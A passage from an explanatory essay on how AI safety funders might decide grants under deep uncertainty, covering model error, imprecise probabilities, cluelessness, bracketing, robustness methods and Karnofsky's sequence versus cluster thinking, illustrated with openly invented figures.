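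Adding more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't fix this problem. With 100 million runs, the funder could report a mean of 6.13 basis points with a margin of error of about 0.02. But just capping each factor at 100% would nearly halve that mean.

Modellers can deal with the flaws they have thought of by including several rival formulas and picking one at random for each run. But Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed.

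Scientists have sometimes given ranges that were much too narrow. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His calculation left out radioactive heating, which nobody had discovered, and the Earth is more than 100 times older than his upper limit. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction involving one form of lithium, which they had left out of their calculations.

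Extremely small probabilities also give a false impression of precision. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The reasoning behind such a figure is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so a listener should treat the figure as a strong opinion that the collider is safe, not as a usable probability.

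An independent argument for the same conclusion helps much more than extra digits in the estimate. A safety case for one particle collider needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. For black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists later gave three arguments instead, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

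If an AI safety funder gets two estimates by completely different methods, and each has an independent 10% chance of being seriously flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are.

### A range of probabilities instead of one

To use the formula, the funder still needs a number for what happens if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that, for the collider, people have very little idea what that number should be. An alternative is imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a set or range of probabilities that are all compatible with the evidence.

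Suppose the invented programme could also speed up AI and so raise the risk by 30 basis points, and the funder can only say that the chance of this is between 0.2% and 2%. On balance, the programme lowers the risk by 0.24 basis points if the chance is 0.2%, but raises it by 0.3 basis points if the chance is 2%.

The natural response is to average over the range, and the sign of the result then depends on how the average is taken. If every percentage between 0.2% and 2% is equally likely, the average is 1.1% and the programme does slight harm, at −0.03 basis points. If the range is spread evenly on a log scale, the average is about 0.8% and the programme does slight good, at +0.07 basis points. Neither method is obviously better, and the choice between them has nothing to do with AI.

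Someone who declines to choose a single probability needs a new decision rule. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. An option is permissible if no other option is better in this sense. Here, both backing the programme and leaving the money unspent are permissible for the funder.

### Cluelessness

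The same difficulty is much larger for anyone who cares about all the consequences of an action, including those centuries away. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of it in *Cluelessness*. Helping an old lady across the road slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and so which children they conceive. One of those children might become a dictator, but not helping her is just as likely to lead to one, so the possibilities cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

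Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is mosquito nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments aren't mirror images, so nothing justifies assuming that they cancel. (A reply, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

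Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put invented numbers on a similar case, a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children:

1. A net is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it.
2. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't.
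3. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets.

The wish has an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets ranges from −60 to 15. Under the maximality rule, the donor may choose either.

The example comes from *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), where Mogensen argues that an impartial donor with imprecise beliefs needn't prefer the malaria charity. He doubts that such a donor would be required to choose work on existential risk either, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims and none is on the way. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

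### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Both of those arguments concern effects that people can describe. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also considers outcomes that nobody has thought of and outcomes that cover very different futures, such as "misaligned AI takes over". He calls this problem unawareness. The possibilities people do think of may also be an unrepresentative sample, because people who like to take action may notice more reasons to act.

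His main example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful goals. He divides the future into four possibilities: rogue AI takes over permanently, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. The value of the research is the change it makes to each probability, multiplied by the value of that future and added up. He then shows three ways for the total to change sign within ranges he considers reasonable:

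| What varies | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent humans' future is worth 2.0 or 0.2, against 0.7 for rogue AI's | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers or raises the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| All or a fifth of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, and that this illustrates his argument that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement on whether the research is better than doing nothing.

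The sign reverses in the first row only if a future run by rogue AI is better than one run by benevolent humans. A funder who measures impact in basis points of AI catastrophe risk has already rejected that assumption. The other two rows are harder to dismiss. Control research could make AI companies complacent or speed up a race that ends in a war with new weapons.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accept that beliefs may be imprecise, but don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one at which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only 0.001 lives in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire. The two sides disagree about how wide the set should be, and neither has a method for measuring that.

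### Do funders have to choose anyway?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and contested probabilities, and have no alternative when doing nothing is just one of the options. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. That seems right, but refusing a grant also has unknown long-run effects, so a funder can't use cluelessness to defend refusal as the cautious default.

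Another reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether their net effect is good or bad doesn't show that they cancel out, and that each newly discovered effect should change one's view of those still undiscovered.

Greaves raises a different difficulty for her own account. Choosing a degree, having a child and going to war all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni thinks these cases differ because people understand them better and have a record of success in similar cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in an essay competition for critiques of his argument, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. The question is far from settled. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched the competition in *Announcing*,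 offering up to $50,000 for a truly exceptional entry.

Imprecise beliefs can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Mogensen describes an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose your probability for some claim ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But the expected value of each bet on its own ranges from negative to positive, so the maximality rule lets you decline both.

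A funder could make the same mistake with two grants, one that helps only if AI alignment is hard and another that helps only if it is easy, but can avoid it by evaluating the grants together. DiGiovanni replies to a related objection, that people with incomplete preferences can be led through trades that leave them worse off. He says this objection assumes that each choice should ignore earlier choices, and he finds that assumption less plausible than his own premises.

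A stricter rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected value. Under this rule, the funder would score the invented programme at −0.3 and refuse it. Mogensen thinks this rule is far too pessimistic to be rationally required, though it may be permissible.

### Setting aside the unclear effects

Kollin and colleagues propose a method called bracketing to recover some guidance. In the version they prefer, the donor finds the largest groups of people for whom it is clear which option is better, and chooses what is best for them. In the charity example, the effect on the future is unclear, so the donor leaves it out and compares only the effects on the two children, which favor nets by 10 to 1.

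Bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. In response, Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that doesn't lead people to give up value and get nothing in return. They also think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work on the far future, a result many AI safety funders would dislike.

Bracketing doesn't settle whether to back the invented programme. The benefit of preventing a catastrophe and the harm of speeding one up would affect the same people, including everyone alive today, so the funder can't set one aside and keep the other. It is more useful when a project clearly helps people now and only its distant effects are unclear.

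The 2026 model from Rethink Priorities uses a simpler method, a cluelessness discount for each time period. A donor who sets the discount to 0 for a period ignores that period, which resembles bracketing. Values between 0 and 1 shrink an effect without changing its sign.

### Choosing options that tolerate error

Info-gap theory avoids probabilities by asking how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Ben-Haim presents it as an alternative to Bayesian adjustment, for which he asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from. For a single option, the formula is:

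robustness = (estimate − lowest acceptable result) / size of one unit of error

Suppose the funder compares the invented programme with a $10 million training course. The funder estimates the programme's benefit at 0.3 basis points, with a unit of error of 0.3, and the course's benefit at 0.2 basis points, with a unit of error of 0.05.

| Lowest acceptable result | Programme's robustness | Course's robustness |
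|---|---|---|
| 0.10 basis points (the $100 million bar) | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.19 basis points | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 basis points | 0.33 | 0 |

A funder who only needs to meet the bar should choose the course, even though its estimate is lower, but one who needs at least 0.19 should choose the programme. Requiring an option to achieve its full estimate leaves no room for error. The method's units of error are also guesses, and because it works outward from the estimate, it offers little protection if the estimate is completely wrong.

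Robust decision-making, which planners use for problems such as water supply, tests each option against many different models and looks for one that does acceptably in most of them. With invented results in basis points, the same comparison might look like this:

| Model | Research programme | Training course |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The work may also speed up dangerous AI | −0.3 | 0.12 |
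| Other funders are more likely to step in | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Dangerous AI arrives in three years | 0 | 0.1 |

The course meets the bar of 0.1 in all four models, but the programme meets it in only two. If independent reviewers checked the programme's results before publication, and this cut the chance of speeding up AI from 2% to 0.2%, the −0.3 in the table would become +0.24. The programme would still be too slow if dangerous AI arrived in three years.

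The verdict depends heavily on which models the funder lists, since the course would no longer do well in every model if the funder added one in which it backfires. The verdict also doesn't account for how likely each model is. If the other three are equally likely, the original programme has the higher expected value whenever the first model has more than about a 66% chance of being right. A funder that goes by expected value and puts that chance between 70% and 95% should therefore choose the programme, and doesn't need to settle on a single number. If the range is 50% to 90%, either option could have the higher expected value, and the course's better worst case is a sensible reason to prefer it.

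## Should explicit calculation or a weighing of perspectives decide?

A funder who tests a project against several models still has to combine the results into one decision. Holden Karnofsky described two ways of doing this in 2014, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, the funder makes a best guess on each question in a single chain of assumptions and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, the funder considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the resulting conclusions so that no uncertain one has much influence.

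### Vaccines or space colonisation

In Karnofsky's example, one charity vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and another does basic research to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker might compare them like this:

1. Estimate the lives the vaccine charity saves per dollar. Halve the figure because the evidence may be too favourable, and halve it again for doubts about the organisation's competence.
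2. Estimate how much the research raises the chance of colonisation, multiply by the number of lives colonisation is worth, and divide by the cost.
3. Cut the result by 95% because it is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccine charity, and by 95% because charities of that kind have a better track record.
4. Fund the charity with the higher figure.

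The vaccine estimate falls to a quarter of its original value, and the space estimate to 1/8,000 of its. Space research therefore ends up with the higher estimate if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the original vaccine estimate. A generous guess about how many people might live in space can easily make it that high.

A cluster thinker considering the same facts chooses the vaccine charity. The vaccine calculation looks good and is unlikely to be badly wrong, which counts strongly for vaccines. The space calculation comes out ahead even after the cuts, but it is so uncertain that this counts only a little. The vaccine charity also seems better run, has more expert support and belongs to a group with a better record, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident of all three.

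The two methods treat large claims differently. In cluster thinking, a very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. Supporters can increase the argument's weight only by making it less uncertain.

Both thinkers calculated expected values, so choosing between their methods isn't a choice between numbers and intuition. The cluster thinker also didn't have to decide that space colonisation is unlikely. When a calculation is reliable enough, as in much of engineering, the two methods give the same answer.

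### Why limit an uncertain argument?

Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad input can ruin the answer. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics has ten conditions, each of which he considers 50 to 80% likely. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, his answer is at least 50,000 times too high. (Chains of probabilities can also come out much too low, as with the multiple-stage fallacy.)

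Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height has a high expected value. It may not help for the person to discount the conclusion because they are drunk, since their judgment about how much to discount is impaired too. A fixed limit on how much any strange argument can count would keep the person safe. Karnofsky thinks such a limit also makes it harder to justify clear harms now with speculative benefits later.

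Robert Wiblin illustrated a drawback of the limit in a comment on GiveWell's post. Suppose a charity that promotes space settlement already scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact but narrowly loses to another charity. If astronomers then discovered that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought, the charity would still lose, because it can't score above 5. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails in the cases that matter most, so it could improve the typical result while lowering the average. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking gives better results on average too.

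Wiblin's concern is serious for AI safety, because the case for it rests largely on uncertain arguments about very high stakes. Karnofsky himself, for example, at first resisted claims about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to depend on naive chains of logic. By 2014 he considered them extremely important and thought he had underestimated how much research supported them.

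Some of the enormous gaps between causes come from inconsistent calculations rather than from sequence thinking itself. The researcher Carl Shulman gave the example of counting effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. A donor who counts them for AI safety should also ask how saving children from malaria affects later generations. Karnofsky agreed that counting them for both would narrow the gaps, but thought the answer would still depend heavily on guesses about indirect effects.

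### A formula for combining perspectives

Karnofsky also tried to derive the limit mathematically. If perspective i gives an estimate eᵢ with uncertainty uᵢ, the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

This discounts enormous, uncertain claims much as his answer to Pascal's mugging did. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, pointed out a case where the formula goes wrong. One model puts a bet's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives 1,089. Each model's margin of error is 1% of its estimate, so it seems odd that the result is so close to the first estimate.

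Beckstead's alternative was to average the estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. With equal probabilities, the average is 5,500. The formula suits independent measurements of the same thing, while Beckstead's method is for rival models of which exactly one is correct. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, noted that real models fit neither case, because they are all partly wrong and share some assumptions. In Beckstead's example, the estimates differ so much relative to their stated errors that a funder should look for a mistake before combining them.

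### Smith's wrong-way reductions

Chris Smith was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of his two and a half years there. In a 2019 post for Coverage Critic, he argued that effective altruists put too much faith in such models. He borrowed the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction", which means replacing a hard problem with a neat method that needs something people don't have, which can leave them with a harder problem than before.

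Smith thinks expected value is often used this way. If a funder knew the probability and value of every outcome, choosing would be simple, but for many decisions nobody knows them. He describes trying to estimate the chance that people will learn to emulate whole brains on computers in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A model uses that figure in exactly the same way as the 50% chance of heads on a coin toss, although his guesses differed by a factor of 100 within a few seconds.

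When asked in the Coverage Critic discussion for a case where this had led to a wrong answer, Smith named deworming in places where nearly all infections are light. GiveWell's estimate relied on a study from an area with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm, and staff used discounts and assumptions to adjust for the differences. Smith thought someone who surveyed experts instead would have funded a different health programme. GiveWell replied that it had asked an adviser, David Roodman, to reassess the evidence independently, had talked to sceptics and had funded research that might prove it wrong.

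Another reply was that the funder should still go by expected value. One commenter argued that a probability has a clear meaning even when the evidence is poor, because it fixes the odds at which someone would bet. Expected-value reasoning can also account for the difference between a well-supported 50% and a wild guess of 50%, since new evidence should move the guess much further. The commenter added that Smith's advice to prefer options that look good under several models is subject to its own version of the optimizer's curse, because a proposal can look good under many models partly by luck.

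That reply shows that a funder can always produce a number, but not that the funder should use it to decide on a $10 million grant. Smith wanted people to be extra sceptical of conclusions in areas where they don't know how accurate their probabilities are, which is a milder position than a ban on numbers. One commenter who agreed with nearly all of Smith's argument worried more about effective altruists using too few numbers than too many.

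People who distrust the numbers have alternatives to gut feeling. A commenter on *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* suggests that if estimates of an action's total effect are hopelessly arbitrary, people could follow other moral views they find plausible. For example, a funder might refuse to pay for research that exposes the public to a serious danger, whatever its expected value.

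### The case for writing the model down

Rethink Priorities made a detailed case for explicit models when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. It argues that anyone who divides money between causes already relies on assumptions about morality, risk and facts. Leaving these assumptions unstated doesn't make them more accurate, and nobody can apply dozens of them consistently in their head, so people fall back on whatever comes to mind most easily.

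Writing the assumptions down lets people disagree more precisely. Rethink Priorities gives an example of vague thinking in which an evaluator calls a project's success "unlikely", which could mean 1% or 0.001%. Those figures imply a thousandfold difference in impact. Two people who have written down their figures can calculate how much each one contributes to their disagreement about a grant. Karnofsky concedes that this is harder with cluster thinking. A cluster thinker who is asked for a reason sometimes gives a single unconvincing one, because the rest are hard to put into words. The commenter Helen Toner noted that this looks very much like rationalisation.

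People choose a model's formulas and inputs, and they can keep adjusting them until they like the result. Rethink Priorities therefore overstates its case when it says that a model makes it harder to fudge the answer because people have to follow the formulas. Karnofsky thinks the important inputs are often such loose guesses that an analyst can reach almost any conclusion. However, a written model does make the fudging easier for others to find.

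An explicit model can also limit the influence of high stakes. One of the methods that Rethink Priorities uses to combine worldviews is Nash bargaining, which treats them like delegates negotiating over a budget. In a simple version, suppose a donor has 80% credence in a worldview that values only global health and 20% in one that values only preventing extinction. The method picks the share x for global health that maximises:

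(a × x)^0.8 × (b × (1 − x))^0.2

Here a and b are the values the two worldviews place on a dollar spent on their own cause. The best share is 80% whatever a and b are, because multiplying b by a million multiplies every possible result by the same factor. If the funder averaged the worldviews' scores instead, it would give everything to extinction prevention once b was high enough. A funder can therefore write down every assumption without letting one enormous number determine the allocation.

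### Evidence from other fields

Studies of forecasting and expert judgement are relevant to both parts of the dispute. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts who made over 82,000 probability forecasts between the 1980s and 2003. He used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities.

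Karnofsky cites Tetlock's ideas in support of cluster thinking, but Tetlock's book also supports formal models. The best human forecasters struggled to predict more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while statistical models fitted to past data predicted about 47%. Sequence thinkers also differ from Tetlock's hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, because a sequence thinker may use a dozen kinds of evidence to choose a model's inputs.

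Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons between expert judgement and simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16%.

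The formulas don't even need carefully chosen weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes describes a study in which 80 judges predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten pieces of information. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the ten pieces of information with equal weights produced a correlation of 0.60.

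This evidence favours written rules over unaided judgement, but not necessarily a chain of multiplied guesses. Dawes's formula adds ten items, so a mistake in one has a limited effect, whereas the estimate for the invented research programme multiplies five factors, so if one is 1,000 times too high, the answer is too. In that respect, his formula is closer to cluster thinking. The formula also worked because people already knew which facts go with good grades. Nobody has a list of past AI safety projects with their effects on the risk of catastrophe, so a funder can't find out which facts predict those effects.

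Good evidence also supports combining forecasts. In *Combining Forecasts* (2001), J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons and found that the errors of an equally weighted average were 3 to 24% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast, and 12.5% smaller on average. Combining helps most when the forecasters use different methods and data, which is hard to arrange in AI safety because evaluators often read the same reports.

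One person who imagines several perspectives gains less than they would by consulting other people. For *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people to guess eight facts twice. Averaging a person's two guesses helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, or about a third as much if the two guesses were three weeks apart. A commenter on GiveWell's post had raised a similar concern, that a cluster thinker has only their own beliefs about other perspectives, and those beliefs may be wrong. This is a reason to ask several people to evaluate a grant separately.

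None of these studies tests Karnofsky's limit on very large claims. They score every question equally, so a forecaster who does well on a hundred ordinary questions but badly on one enormously important one still looks good, which is the failure Wiblin fears. Checking whether this happens would require a record of projects whose values turned out to differ by factors of thousands, along with estimates people made beforehand.

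### Both methods applied to the invented programme

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two $10 million projects, the invented five-factor research programme or a training course. The original estimates are 0.3 basis points for the programme and 0.2 for the course, so a sequence thinker who relies only on these estimates would fund the programme.

A cluster thinker might score the choice as follows, with more points for perspectives that seem more reliable:

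| Perspective | Favours | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Five-factor estimate | Programme | 15 |
| Outside reviewers | Programme | 20 |
| Track record of similar projects | Course | 30 |
| Competence of the team | Course | 20 |
| Chance of doing serious harm | Course | 15 |

The course wins by 65 points to 35. Like the five factors, the points are guesses, but no single mistake in them is likely to matter much. The estimate's weight would have to rise from 15 points to more than 45 to change the decision.

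A more careful sequence thinker can reach the same verdict by including some of these concerns in the calculation. If results from similar programmes lower the estimated chance of success from 5% to about 3.2%, the expected benefit falls to 0.19 basis points. Including a 0.2% chance of raising the risk by 30 basis points reduces the expected benefit further, to 0.13, which is less than the course's 0.2.

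The methods can give different answers when someone makes a much larger claim. Suppose the researchers argue that success would remove all of the risk their work addresses, instead of a tenth of it. If they are right, the programme's benefits are ten times as large. A sequence thinker who gives the argument a 10% chance of being correct expects 0.30 basis points from the programme and funds it. One who gives it a 2% chance expects 0.16 and still chooses the course. The decision changes at about 4%.

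The cluster thinker still gives the five-factor estimate 15 points and funds the course. If the argument has a 10% chance of being right, this loses a third of the money's expected benefit. But the sequence thinker may have no good reason to choose 10% over 2%, and people who want the grant have an incentive to argue for 10%. The limit on large claims is most useful when the funder can't tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones. A funder with the expertise to examine the claim should do so rather than rely on the limit.

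### Procedures that mix the two

Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to make decisions. He thinks sequence thinking is better at producing new ideas, because it lets people follow an argument to a strange conclusion without dismissing it early. It also makes their reasoning easier for others to criticise. He believes the world needs more sequence thinking. He wrote that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses had probably helped more by making staff clarify and debate their views than by showing which top charities were best.

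He makes an exception for small bets on new ideas, even ideas that are probably wrong according to cluster thinking. The bet should help people test and improve the idea, and shouldn't crowd out more promising bets. His example is GiveWell's first recommendations, in 2006 and 2007. Its estimates of the cost per life saved were too optimistic, but the attention they attracted helped it develop better methods. Similarly, a funder unsure about the research programme's tenfold claim could spend $500,000 on an experiment that might refute it before committing $10 million.

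Manifund spreads grant decisions across individuals instead of combining their views. Its page lists 22 regrantors, each of whom can recommend grants, and a total of $5.1 million in 331 grants, or about $15,000 each. A project that only one regrantor believes in can still get money, so unusual ideas have a better chance than if everyone had to agree. The small size of the grants also limits how much money a mistake can waste.

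Other funders let one perspective screen out applicants before anyone estimates impact. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. This gives its staff fewer weak proposals to read, but it excludes good researchers whom those experts don't know. A comment on *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes questions about whether the applicant is right for the project, how competent they are and what their references say. These questions are easier to answer than how much a project would affect the risk of catastrophe, and a funder can later check whether the answers predicted which teams delivered.

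A funder who uses both methods will sometimes get conflicting answers, which Cotton-Barratt recommends treating as a reason to recheck the assumptions. If the five-factor estimate puts the research programme at $33 million per basis point but experienced reviewers think it is a poor use of money, the funder can ask each reviewer which factor looks wrong. Reviewers may name a factor the funder can investigate, such as whether another team is already doing the work, or something the model leaves out. Cotton-Barratt also warns that if the funder adjusts the models until they agree, the agreement is no longer much evidence that they are right.
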